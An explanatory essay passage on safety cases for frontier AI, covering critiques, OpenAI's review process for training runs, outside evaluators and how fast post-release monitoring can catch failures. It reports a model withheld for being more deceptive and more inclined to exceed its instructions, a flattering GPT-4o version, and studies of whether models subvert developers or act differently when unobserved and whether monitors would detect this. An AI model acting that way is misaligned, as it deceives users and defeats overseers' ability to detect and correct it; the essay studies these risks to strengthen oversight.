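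Buhl and colleagues' *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) was an early proposal to use safety cases for frontier models. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that such cases concentrate on the moment of release. In their view, the argument is too often just that the developer looked for problems in the finished model and found none. Engineers in other industries begin the safety case before they build anything and maintain it until the product leaves service. An aircraft engine is safe to use because of decisions made throughout its design, so its safety case includes those decisions as well as test results.

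That criticism is fair, since passing a test proves little about rare failures. But Boeing's engineers had a long list of past engine shutdowns and knew which design changes would prevent them. AI developers have only begun to compile such a list, and they often can't tell which training decision caused a behaviour. Starting the safety case earlier won't give them that knowledge.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, says that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for good results. The company calls a full safety case an "aspirational north star" and admits that it is difficult to make one as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. Its guidelines cover training runs but not the release of the finished model,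 as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, describes how OpenAI reviews the safety case for a training run. Someone outside the team that wrote the case looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissent, which the training team must answer. Senior leaders then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. Training stops automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert in time. If somebody later finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security vulnerability, OpenAI should be ready to pause every affected run. By November the company said it had introduced safety cases.

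Critics doubt that anybody knows enough to write a safety case. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, argues in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that completing OpenAI's whole list would not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced model, though he still wants OpenAI to do it. David Robinson, who helped write the company's rules for dangerous capabilities before he left, has called for "new science" to keep autonomous systems under control. People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace* reports that he also thinks releasing models and fixing problems as they appear is no longer good enough. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has argued that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should focus on collecting evidence.

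The best reply is that an honest safety case shows where evidence is missing. A developer that has to write "the model will behave the same way when it thinks nobody is watching" must give evidence for that claim, and a reviewer can see whether the evidence comes only from tests the model could recognise. Feakins and colleagues answer Greenblatt similarly, saying that a proper case involves gathering evidence about risk throughout development. But exposing a gap protects people only if someone then refuses to approve the system.

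OpenAI has held back a model at least once, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal tests found that it was more deceptive than its predecessor and more inclined to exceed its instructions. That decision followed bad test results, which are easier to act on than missing evidence. If a model had passed every test but one step of the safety argument had no evidence to support it, holding the model back would be harder, especially if a competitor was about to release its own.

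Outside reviewers could make refusal more likely. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations to examine its models and safeguards. One of them, Apollo Research, will assess four claims, including that models have not tried to subvert their developers during internal use and that any reasoning behind such an attempt would be detectable. The first of these depends on the second, because a clean record is weak evidence if the monitors couldn't have detected an attempt. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* objects that the assessors do not get the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised. Apollo can publish unfavourable findings, but OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information.

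OpenAI's leaders have since proposed requiring every developer to prove that its safeguards are adequate before a model passes an agreed level of capability. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), they left open how to enforce this and what part governments would play.

### Can surveillance after release act fast enough?

Regulators who accept weak evidence before release are relying on somebody to catch the failures afterwards. Take the earlier example of a chatbot version that gives dangerous advice in one conversation in a million, or 100 times a day. If users report one failure in 100, and the company needs five reports to recognise a pattern, about 500 failures will happen over five days before it does. If the company takes three more days to withdraw the version, another 300 will follow. The expected total is roughly

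m/r + V × p × T,

where m is the number of reports needed, r is the share of failures that somebody reports, V is the number of conversations a day, p is the chance of failure in each, and T is the number of days from recognition to withdrawal.

Starting with 1% of users does not reduce the first term. At one failure a day, the company would need about 500 days to collect five reports, and a two-week trial would have only a 13% chance of producing at least one. Better detection helps more. If automatic monitors caught half the failures, the company would typically detect five within two and a half hours, after about ten had occurred. Most of the remaining harm would then depend on how quickly the company acted.

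*OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that, for some of its internal work, OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. If the alert is about a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. In the example above, a one-hour response in public use would allow only about four further failures. But a monitor can raise an alarm only about behaviour it can recognise. OpenAI took about four days to begin withdrawing the flattering version of GPT-4o, partly because it had not tested for flattery.

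Reports to governments come too late to stop a fault like this in its first hours. California generally allows 15 days to report a critical incident, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. The EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models allows two to 15 days, depending on the harm. US medical device makers usually have 30 days. These periods begin only when the company learns of the problem. The reports can still help a regulator spot a pattern across several companies or order a lasting correction.

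A developer can withdraw a model quickly if it runs the model on its own computers, because it can switch every user back to the previous version. It can't retrieve copies of a model it has published for anyone to download.

Slow harm is a more serious problem for surveillance. Suppose the version instead starts 100 people a day on a harmful dependence that nobody can recognise for six months. About 18,000 people would be affected before the first case became visible, and a one-hour response would not help them. If only 1% of users had the version during those six months, about 180 people would be affected. Starting small therefore helps most with slow failures, but only if the small stage lasts longer than the harm takes to appear. A developer whose newest model may lead the field for seven weeks has a strong commercial reason not to wait that long.
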